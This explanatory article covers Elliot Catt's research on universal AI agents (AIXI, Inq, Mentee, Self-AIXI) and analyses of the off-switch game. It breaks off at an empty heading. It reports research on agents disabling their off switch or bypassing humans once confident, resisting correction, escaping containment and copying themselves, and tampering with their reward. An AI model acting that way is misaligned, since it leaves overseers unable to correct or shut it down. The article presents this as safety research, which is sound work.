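# Elliot Catt on universal agents, variants of AIXI and the off-switch game

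## Who is Elliot Catt, and what is a universal agent?

Elliot Catt is a computer scientist who works on universal artificial intelligence, the mathematical theory of an agent that could learn to act well in any world a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter founded the theory in 2000 when he defined an idealised agent that he named AIXI. Catt came to it from mathematics. The first paper in the database entry *Elliot Catt* is on number theory and dates from 2016. The next, from 2017, is about when a robot should let a human switch it off, and he wrote it with members of Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. According to his doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), he did his research at ANU from July 2018 to April 2022, supervised by Hutter and Joel Veness.

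Catt has co-written papers with researchers at Google DeepMind since 2022. By 2024 he was a research scientist at DeepMind in London, according to the biographical note in the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024). Hutter had moved there in 2019. The ML Anthology page *Catt, Elliot* lists seven conference papers between 2019 and 2024, two on universal agents and five on what neural networks can learn.

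A universal agent is a theoretical agent designed to learn and act well across a very large class of environments, typically all computable ones. AIXI is the standard example, and Catt's agents are variants of it.

### From prediction to AIXI

The theory treats every task as an exchange in turns. The agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. Both a robot and a chess program fit this scheme. The chess program's environment is the board and the opponent, and it receives a reward for winning. These definitions do not require the world to have fixed laws or ever to return to an earlier state. Genewein, Franklin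 and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that standard reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, does make such assumptions.

The value of a policy in an environment is the expected discounted sum of its future rewards. For a policy π, an environment ν and the present step t,

V(π, ν) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …]

where r is the reward at each step, γ the weight on that reward, and Γₜ the sum of all weights from step t onwards. E stands for the expectation, given the history so far. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. If the weights shrink by a tenth at every step, a reward of 1 at each step for ever has value 1, while a single reward of 1 now, with nothing after it, has value 0.1.

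An agent that knew its environment could in principle work through every continuation and pick the policy with the highest value. A universal agent does not know its environment, so it has to predict. Catt illustrates the problem with the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. The digits of π fit it, and so do the digits of 355/113, which first differ from those of π at the eighth digit. In the theory, the agent keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer output x.

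Because so much depends on K, Catt and Michael Norrish proved its basic theorems in HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof, in work published in 2021. One is the invariance theorem, which says that changing the universal computer changes K by at most a constant. Another is the Kraft inequality, which says that the sum of 2^(−length) is at most 1 for any set of programs in which none is the beginning of another, so these numbers can serve as probabilities. They also proved that no program can compute K. In the longer term, they aimed to check the theorems about AIXI in the same way.

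Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts by taking a weighted average over all computable hypotheses, with more weight on simpler ones. If coin flips supply the program for a universal computer, M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Each program of length ℓ that produces such an output contributes 2^(−ℓ) to M(x), the chance of flipping exactly that program. The predicted probability that a 1 comes after x is M(x1)/M(x). If the data come from a computable source μ, the expected sum of the squared errors over infinitely many predictions is at most K(μ) · ln 2 / 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. For a source with a 100-bit program, that is about 35.

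Hutter applied the same idea to environments that respond to actions. The environment mixture, ξ, is the weighted average of all environments the agent considers possible, where each environment ν starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)). After every observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the observation, then rescales the weights.

To illustrate the update, suppose an agent considers only two environments, A and B. In both, it can wait and receive a certain reward of 0.65, or press a button that gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The button gives 1 half the time in A and nine times in ten in B. A's shortest program has 3 bits and B's has 4, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. Under the mixture, the expected reward from pressing is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.9, or about 0.63, slightly less than the reward for waiting.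 If the agent presses and receives 1, Bayes' rule multiplies A's weight by 0.5 and B's by 0.9. After rescaling, A has 0.53 and B has 0.47, and the expected reward from pressing rises to 0.69. If the agent had received 0 instead, A's weight would have risen to 0.91.

With one step left, this agent would wait. With two steps left and no discounting, it should press first, because a reward on the first press would make the second press better than waiting. That plan is worth 1.308 in total, against 1.30 for waiting twice. The agent therefore explores because doing so raises its expected total reward, without a separate bonus for curiosity.

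AIXI is the agent that takes the action with the highest expected reward under the universal environment mixture. In the version with a fixed last step m, which appears in Catt and Hutter (2020), *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, its action at step k is

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs q that, given the agent's actions, would output the history so far plus one possible continuation. The bracket adds up the rewards in that continuation. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from step m to the present, averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the best action at each of the agent's turns. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares this with an idealised chess computer that plays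 perfectly by considering every combination of moves, except that AIXI also considers every way the universe might be.

No computer can run AIXI. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever halt. So no procedure can settle which programs belong in the last sum, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print the right string at the next. Catt and Hutter cite Solomonoff's result that any predictor with the error bound given above must be incomputable, so a cleverer definition would not remove the problem. Programmers can build only simplified versions. The best known, MC-AIXI-CTW, considers only environments in which the next symbol depends on a limited stretch of the recent past, and it plans by sampling possible futures.

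In the 2020 report, Catt and Hutter examine how much a quantum computer would help in computing the speed prior, Jürgen Schmidhuber's variant of Solomonoff's prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length. For a version restricted to programs of a fixed length n, the ordinary algorithm takes time of order n⁴ · 2ⁿ, and a quantum counting algorithm takes n⁴ · 2^(n/2). This quadratic speed-up cuts the exponential factor at n = 40 from about a trillion to about a million, but the running time still grows exponentially with n. Catt and Hutter get an exponential speed-up only for a cruder substitute, and they only conjecture that it predicts well enough. A quantum computer still cannot compute Solomonoff's full prior or AIXI, because it can compute only what an ordinary computer could compute given more time.

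### What "optimal" means

AIXI, often described as the most intelligent agent possible, is guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher value in the mixture ξ. Genewein and colleagues stress that this guarantee concerns an average over environments. AIXI does not collect the highest reward in each one.

Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter proposed with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, uses that same average as a score. The intelligence of a policy is Υ(π) = V(π, ξ), its value in the universal mixture before anything has happened. The measure formalises their verbal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AIXI scores highest by construction, so the claim that it is the most intelligent agent is only as good as this definition. One can reasonably object that performance averaged over all computable worlds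 matters little to people who live in one of them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads.

A more demanding standard is asymptotic optimality, which concerns long-run performance. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its value approaches, with probability one, the best value achievable from the history the agent has actually reached. This dependence on the agent's history has consequences for safety. Weaker versions require only that the shortfall vanish on average over time, or in expectation.

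AIXI fails the strong standard, and the button example shows how an agent of its kind can go wrong. If the agent plays forever with discounting, a run of bad luck in environment B can make it so confident that it is in A that another press no longer seems worthwhile. From then on it waits, which teaches it nothing, and earns 0.65 a step when it could earn 0.9, even though it has been Bayes-optimal throughout. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not become optimal in every computable environment. The thesis is not quite consistent on this point. Catt writes that AIXI eventually acts as well as the optimal agent for any environment in its class, but reports Orseau's proof a page later. The positive theorem requires that a single policy can learn to do well in every environment of the class.

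### The ANU group and the safety theory

Catt joined a group that was already using AIXI to study how advanced agents might go wrong. Tom Everitt did most to turn the group towards safety. Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of doing its task. Their agent treats reward as evidence about what it should value. A constraint on its actions, defined in terms of its own beliefs, removes the incentive to tamper without a list of forbidden acts. Everitt and Hutter (2018) then categorised the sources of misalignment in reinforcement learning, such as misspecified rewards, and matched each with ways to remove it. Everitt was also first author of the group's 2016 paper on agents that can rewrite their own policy or goals, written with Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter. Catt had no part in that paper, and his publication list includes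 no work on self-modification.

Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that several of AIXI's attractive properties are either trivial or depend heavily on the choice of universal computer, and that an unlucky choice can make AIXI explore far too little. Leike also showed that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in expectation. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

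Michael Cohen was first author of the two papers, written with Catt and Hutter, that introduced the agents Inq and Mentee. Mentee learns from a human mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also uses a mentor. Its agent can never rule out that some event it has not yet seen will bring the worst possible reward from then on. When this possibility lowers the agent's expected value below a threshold, it hands control to the mentor. The share of steps on which it does so shrinks towards zero.

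### Catt's case for the theory

Catt's thesis is that universal artificial intelligence is "a viable and realistic approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. His reasons are that better and better approximations of AIXI will eventually be practical, and that theorems about AIXI and related agents can guide the work in the meantime.

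The first reason, at least as Catt put it in 2022, has held up poorly. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, accept that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI and that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. They still see a connection between the theory and modern AI, because they think most of AIXI's work could in principle be done by its predictor, and large language models are primarily predictors. Catt's 2023 paper on the agent Self-AIXI is part of their evidence for the claim about AIXI. They call the argument neither complete nor conclusive.

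Catt made a separate argument, about safety, in a talk to the online seminar community Metauni while he was at DeepMind. According to a listener's brief notes, he said that highly capable AI might threaten human survival and that the ideal course would be to run experiments on AGI. Since no AGI existed, the next best thing was a mathematical model of how an optimal system would act. The notes are too short to show how he qualified this. The argument holds only to the extent that real systems resemble an agent that maximises expected reward. One known difference is that AIXI stands outside its environment, whereas a real AI runs on hardware that it, or anyone else, can alter.

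The textbook, which Catt began as a doctoral project and which appeared in May 2024, is the fullest statement of the programme. Its sixteen chapters cover Bayesian prediction, AIXI and its variants, and algorithms that a student can implement. Chapter 15 covers AGI safety, and chapter 16 covers the philosophy of AI, including whether anyone can build superintelligent agents and whether someone inevitably will. The opening chapter, which the thesis includes in adapted form, describes an approach to safety that takes AIXI as a model of how an AGI would behave, sets out several safety problems, and uses what is known about AIXI to solve or avoid them.

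That opening chapter also explains why Catt and his coauthors think the problems are serious. A nuclear weapon left alone does nothing, they write, whereas an AGI may reason about the precautions around it. Simple goals go wrong in obvious ways. An agent told to remove all suffering, for example, could do so by killing every creature able to suffer. They expect that an agent that had escaped containment would copy itself, act against anything that threatened its goal, and resist correction, because a change of goal would be a loss judged by its current goal.

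## When should a robot let a human switch it off?

An agent that maximises a fixed objective has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody built in a wish to survive, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg, Böörs, Catt, Everitt and Hutter, lists four ways to build a corrigible agent.

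Designers can make an agent indifferent by giving it the same utility whether or not people intervene. They can keep it ignorant, so it never learns that shutdown is possible. They can make it suicidal, so it shuts itself down as soon as it can do damage. Or they can leave it uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask someone who knows.

An indifferent agent has no reason to disable its off switch or to protect it. An ignorant agent is safe only while it remains ignorant, and a suicidal one stops working just when it becomes capable. Uncertainty can give an agent a reason to keep the switch working, and this is the approach Catt and his coauthors analyse.

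### The original game

The model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering one action, which would give a human some utility U. The robot wants U to be as high as possible but does not know what it is. The human knows U but cannot fully describe her preferences to the robot. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for instance by disabling the switch, and the human gets U.
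- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.
- It can shut itself down, and the human gets 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. A robot never does worse by deferring to such a human, because the human stops every harmful action, giving a payoff of 0, and lets every useful one go ahead. If U is equally likely to be 10 or −10, acting is worth 0 on average and deferring is worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is strictly best whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

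The result depends on the human's choice being linked to U and on the robot being uncertain about U. If lightning sometimes hit the switch, the robot would learn nothing about U from a shutdown, so waiting for the lightning could never be better than the better of acting and shutting down. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might decide wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

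For humans who sometimes err, they assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². They model the human with a soft-max rule, under which she allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). With β = 1, she wrongly allows an action worth −1 about 27% of the time, but one worth −5 less than 1% of the time. As β grows, her choice approaches a coin flip. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is then

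Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U. A correction is a human decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring therefore helps when the robot is unsure and the human's decision responds to U, and it does the most harm when the robot has a strong opinion that the human often overrules.

Designers cannot simply make the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations with noisy evidence about U, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but eventually reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions available.

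### The 2017 analysis

Game theory assumes rational players, so a human who errs at random does not quite fit. Wängberg and colleagues replace her with a rational player who has the human's real utility function most of the time and its exact opposite the rest of the time. This player behaves just as the human does. The human has only two options, so a mistake always means picking the worse one for her, which a player with the opposite goals would do on purpose.

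In game theory, a player called Nature makes the chance moves. Here Nature draws U and then the human's type, and the robot sees neither draw. The human's choice depends only on her type and on whether U is positive or negative, so there are four cases. The robot and the human want the same thing in two of them and are opponents in the other two, where they disagree about what is good for her even though the robot's purpose is to serve her.

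The analysis needs five numbers, all of them the robot's own estimates:

- p, the chance that U is at least 0
- g, the average of U when it is at least 0
- b, the average of U when it is negative
- r, the chance that the human allows the action when U is at least 0
- q, the chance that the human stops the action when U is negative

Shutting down is worth 0. Acting is worth pg + (1 − p)b, whatever the human is like. Deferring takes one more step. When the action is good, the human allows it with chance r, which contributes prg, and a mistaken stop contributes 0. When the action is bad, a correct stop contributes 0, but with chance 1 − q she lets it through, which contributes (1 − p)(1 − q)b. The value of deferring is the sum:

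prg + (1 − p)(1 − q)b

Subtracting this from the value of acting shows that acting is better when

p(1 − r)g + (1 − p)qb > 0

The first term is what the robot gains by overriding mistaken stops, and the second, which is negative, is what it loses by overriding correct ones. Their sum is the probability that the human would stop the action times the average value of U in those cases. So the robot bypasses the human exactly when it would still choose to act after seeing her reach for the switch.

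The main theorem and its corollary in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* contain misprints, so the formulas above follow the proofs. In the value of deferring, the theorem has q where it should have 1 − q, although its proof derives the right term. As printed, the theorem implies that deferring to a perfectly rational human is worth no more than acting. The corollary omits the term pg, and without it the robot could never prefer acting to deferring.

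Suppose a good action is worth 10 on average and a bad one −20. The human allows 90% of good actions and stops 80% of bad ones.

| Chance that the action is good | Shut down | Act | Defer | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | −14 | −1.4 | Shut down |
| 0.60 | 0 | −2 | 3.8 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.35 | Act |

The robot defers when p lies between about 0.31 and 0.94. Above that range the human is just as reliable, but the robot is confident enough to act without consulting her. If the robot is overconfident and believes p is 0.95 when it is really 0.60, it will act and lose 2 on average, when deferring would have gained 3.8.

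### How general is the result?

Wängberg and colleagues claim to describe completely what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The formula holds for any belief about U, but only if the human's chance of error does not depend on the size of U once its sign is given. The proof multiplies the average size of U by the average chance of a correct decision, which does not generally equal the average of their product.

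For example, suppose U is equally likely to be 1 or 19, so the action is always good and g is 10. The human errs half the time when U is 1 and never when it is 19, so r is 0.75. The formula gives deferring a value of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. The true value is ½ × ½ × 1 + ½ × 19 = 9.75, because she errs only when U is 1, when a mistake loses little.

The gap can change the robot's decision. If there is also a 5% chance that the action is bad and worth −20, and the human stops 80% of bad actions, then acting is worth 8.5. The formula gives deferring a value of about 6.9, so the robot would bypass the human. The true value of deferring is about 9.1, which makes it the better choice.

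The formula for the value of deferring is correct if g is the average utility of the good actions that the human allows, and b that of the bad actions she allows. In the example where the only utilities are 1 and 19, the allowed actions have an average utility of 13, and 0.75 × 13 gives the correct value, 9.75. The formula for the value of acting keeps the original g and b.

The assumption also excludes the soft-max human, who errs less as the stakes rise and is the case the 2017 analysis was meant to generalise. For such a person, the formula undervalues deferring and makes a robot bypass people too often. If people instead misjudge large effects more often than small ones, as they may with complex or unfamiliar proposals, the formula overvalues deferring and the robot bypasses them too rarely.

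Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already written down an expression that holds for any belief the robot has and any pattern of human error. They define the advantage of deferring as E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}, where π(U) is the human's chance of allowing an action worth U. They needed the normal distribution only to turn this into an explicit formula. The 2017 analysis is less general than claimed, but it breaks these averages into quantities that a designer can examine one at a time, which makes it easier to see why a robot might stop deferring.

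### Misleading answers

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the off-switch game does not give its supporters the proof they want that a robot will always defer. Neth considers an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. But her answers may be wrong because of noise in the communication or self-deception, and asking becomes the worse choice if the chance of a wrong answer is above about 1.2%.

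The 2017 formula gives the same threshold, with p = 0.9, g = 45, b = −5 and r = q. Both analyses assume that mistakes are equally likely whatever the stakes, which is why the threshold is so low. Neth's Alice, for example, is as likely to refuse a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. If she mistakenly refused only hotels that she would barely enjoy, she could turn down every one worth less than 10, a tenth of all cases, before booking without asking did as well as asking. The 1.2% therefore depends heavily on which mistakes people make. Neth's general point still holds, because if Alice errs at any fixed rate regardless of the stakes, a sufficiently confident robot will not ask.

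One reply is that a robot should not defer to someone who is probably wrong. In support, *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Smitha Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by obeying her. Neth accepts that the robot may be acting rationally by its own standards, but answers that everything then depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance, but specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

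Another reply is that failures to defer might be very rare. Neth responds that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. He does not estimate how often a robot would fail to defer, so his argument shows that deference isn't guaranteed without showing that it would usually fail.

He also questions whether a robot would value information at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. That theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that sees any chance that it will update wrongly will, in some situations, do better by refusing free information. Designers might also want agents that give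 extra weight to the worst case, which sometimes avoid evidence because it could mislead them.

### Private information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the human perfectly rational and drop a different assumption, that she knows everything the robot knows. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

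| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. Because the assistant stays silent about legacy code, she can infer that the code is modern when it does ask.

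Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows. They also show that telling the human more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but when she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Letting the assistant send her a short message before it acts can also make it defer less often.

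All these plans maximise the payoff that the human and the assistant share. Garber and colleagues argue that a plan that avoids shutdown to maximise this payoff may still be bad, because the payoff function may leave out part of what people care about. They do not know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### What the robot has to learn

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive that the 2017 model represents an irrational human as one who minimises her own utility. This objection matters little when she has only two options, because the calculation comes out the same. It would matter with three or more, because a person who errs does not usually pick the worst one. They also object, correctly, that the robot in the 2017 model never learns the human's preferences. The five numbers are inputs,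 and the model does not specify where they come from.

In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game, the human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these and then decides whether to defer. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. They also find that when communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will act without deferring even to a rational human.

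In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. They point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, study her, and then decide for itself whether to act. Their model covers a single decision and does not determine when this would happen.

### Corrigibility without uncertainty

Every version of the game so far assumes that the robot already aims at what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such a robot is a difficult open problem, and instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of utility functions to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025),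 this kind of framework, which ranks some goals strictly above others, does not require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences. Elliott Thornley has proposed agents with incomplete preferences, which have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so they don't need to be uncertain about their objective either.

Like the indifference approach, these proposals aim to make an agent accept shutdown whatever it believes about people. They avoid the weakness that the 2017 formula exposes, where a robot stops deferring as its confidence grows. But the agent can't tell a competent adult from a toddler unless designers add that ability separately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the desired behaviour relative to particular circumstances. It also drops Thornley's requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions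 would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

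## What do Catt's variants of AIXI achieve, and at what risk?

The agents that Catt and his coauthors built on AIXI, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, act forever in an environment they have to learn about, so they must decide how much to explore. AIXI itself can stop exploring too early. Two of the agents, Inq and Mentee, explore in different ways. Catt says his main contribution to the papers on both agents was the experiments.

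### Exploring by expeditions

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under its environment mixture, as AIXI does. At every step, it also has some chance of following an expedition instead, which is a plan for the next m steps with an action for every possible observation. Inq picks the plan with the highest expected information gain, which measures how much it learns about its environment by how far the weights on the possible environments shift.

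The chance of taking the next step of an m-step expedition is

min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G}

where G is the expected information gain and η is a constant. For a three-step expedition the cap is 1/36. Inq decides afresh at every step, so it draws all three steps of a given expedition with a chance of at most 1 in 46,656. This looks wasteful, but an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would keep giving up a large part of its value.

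Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, which nobody had previously shown to be possible. Inq's initial weights leave it only a finite amount of information to gain, and the proof builds on this. If its chance of exploring stayed above some fixed level, it would gain an infinite amount, so that chance must fall to zero. This can happen only if even the most informative expeditions would yield almost no new information. By then Inq can predict the results of any plan of a given length, so it can pick a nearly optimal one.

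The proof assumes that the environment is computable and that the agent does not become more and more farsighted over time. Ordinary geometric discounting meets the second condition. Inq is incomputable, and Cohen and his coauthors point out that no computable policy could meet this standard in every computable environment.

Catt tested a simplified Inq in grid worlds where one cell gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. In 50 simulations on a 10×10 grid, it did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp, another agent that explores to gain information. On a 20×20 grid, it beat Thompson sampling and matched BayesExp. The thesis summary's claim that Inq can outperform "other known asymptotically optimal agents" is therefore too strong. The grids also contained nothing that could harm an agent.

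### Why thorough exploration ends badly

An agent that wrecks itself on the first step and receives zero reward from then on still counts as strongly asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from that point. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that something like this must happen in dangerous environments.

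In their theorem, an event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability above zero. The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward for ever. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for any event, with probability one, the event either happens or stops being accessible infinitely often.

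To see why, suppose an agent has pressed a red button ten times and never presses it again. Some computable environment is identical to the true one except that an eleventh press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, it could always reach a value of 1 by pressing the button but never does, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore press the button again, and the same argument applies after every later press.

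The argument applies to any computable behaviour in any situation that keeps recurring, including behaviour that might destroy the agent. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that are optimal only on average over time, when the dangers arise on a steady share of steps.

If destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, since an advanced agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself has presumably lost most of its power to act. This interpretation is not part of the proof. They accept that destruction could become inaccessible for other reasons, and a chess program never had access to it. The theorem matters for safety where serious dangers keep recurring. It does not apply to AIXI because AIXI may stop exploring, which they consider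 reasonable in the circumstances.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Mentee, introduced in the same paper, explores only by letting a mentor, who may be human, choose the action. It is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy by watching. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability one, Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proofs require that the true environment and mentor policy are among those Mentee considers, and that Mentee does not grow ever more farsighted. The mentor need not be an expert, and Mentee may end up doing better than the mentor.

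Neither result guarantees safety. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward, if it wrongly generalises from what it has seen. Mentee is also compared with a mentor who starts from wherever Mentee has ended up, so the comparison holds even in a trap where the mentor could do no better. Cohen and colleagues say that a mentor who can recognise dangerous actions should veto them. They designed Mentee for cases where a mentor avoids dangerous sequences of actions because they are complex and unfamiliar, without knowing that they are dangerous.

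Catt's test used a 10×10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. Only Mentee had the mentor's help, so its advantage over these agents is unsurprising. Its advantage over the mentor is more informative because it shows that Mentee could learn to collect rewards as well as avoid traps. Catt did not test a mentor who sometimes makes fatal mistakes.

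### An agent that predicts itself

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) took AIXI as the standard for their next agent to match. They note that agents which meet the asymptotic standards are certain to die. They aimed to replace AIXI's exhaustive planning with learning. Programs such as AlphaZero already do something similar when they train a network to predict the moves their own search has found.

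The new agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's environment mixture ξ and adds a policy mixture ζ, a weighted average over policies it might be following. It updates ζ by Bayes' rule after each of its own actions, just as it updates ξ after each observation. Suppose it gives equal weight to a policy that always presses a button and one that presses it half the time. It then predicts that it will press the button with probability 0.75. After one press, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the predicted probability of another press rises to 0.83.

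To choose an action after history h, Self-AIXI computes

arg maxₐ Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the expected value, under ξ, of taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. AIXI would instead assume the best possible action at every later step. Self-AIXI improves on its predicted behaviour by one action, the policy mixture learns from that action, and the next choice improves on the updated prediction.

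The argument that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's has three steps:

1. If Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class that ζ averages over, ζ comes to predict the agent's actions accurately on the histories it actually produces.
2. Choosing the best single action then hardly improves on what ζ predicts. The expected improvement falls below any positive number β.
3. If no single change of action helps by more than β, the expected shortfall from the best achievable value is less than β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), where γ is the discount factor. As β shrinks to zero, so does the shortfall.

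The number α limits how much worse the agent's prospects may be after actions it does not take. Averaged over the agent's histories, the shortfall one step after the worst available action must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action it takes, and 1 + α must be less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, the first average shortfall can be at most about 11% larger than the second. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy".

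The abstract omits both this condition and the requirement that the agent's own policy belong to the class. Catt and colleagues list the requirement as a limitation and leave finding interesting classes that satisfy it to future work. They only conjecture that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy, except in exotic classes of environments.

The main theorem also measures value by the agent's own beliefs, ξ. To show that Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI in the true environment, Catt and his coauthors also assume that ξ comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI. Accurate predictions about Self-AIXI's own behaviour do not guarantee this, because Self-AIXI might never try what AIXI would do.

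### Why the conjecture matters

Suppose an agent can stop and receive 0.3 now, or continue. If it continues twice, it receives 1 at the next step, which is worth 0.9 today. If it continues once and then stops, it receives nothing. AIXI would continue.

Self-AIXI's choice depends on how it expects to act later. If it gives itself a 0.2 chance of following through, it values continuing at 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so it stops. It would continue only if it gave itself a chance of more than one in three. Yet it would have followed through, because after continuing once it would have faced a choice between 1 and nothing. Since it never reaches that choice, its policy mixture never gets evidence that it would follow through.

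After stopping, the agent has nothing more to gain, so its shortfall is 0. After continuing once, the predicted value is 0.2 but 1 is achievable, so the shortfall is 0.8. The condition on α rules out this pattern, in which the agent has a large shortfall only in situations it never reaches.

This illustration is not a counterexample to the theorem, which excludes such cases by assumption and concerns long-run behaviour. A broad policy mixture might also learn from other situations that the agent always takes a large reward when the reward is one step away. The conjecture leaves open whether the mixture would learn this often enough.

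### The experiment

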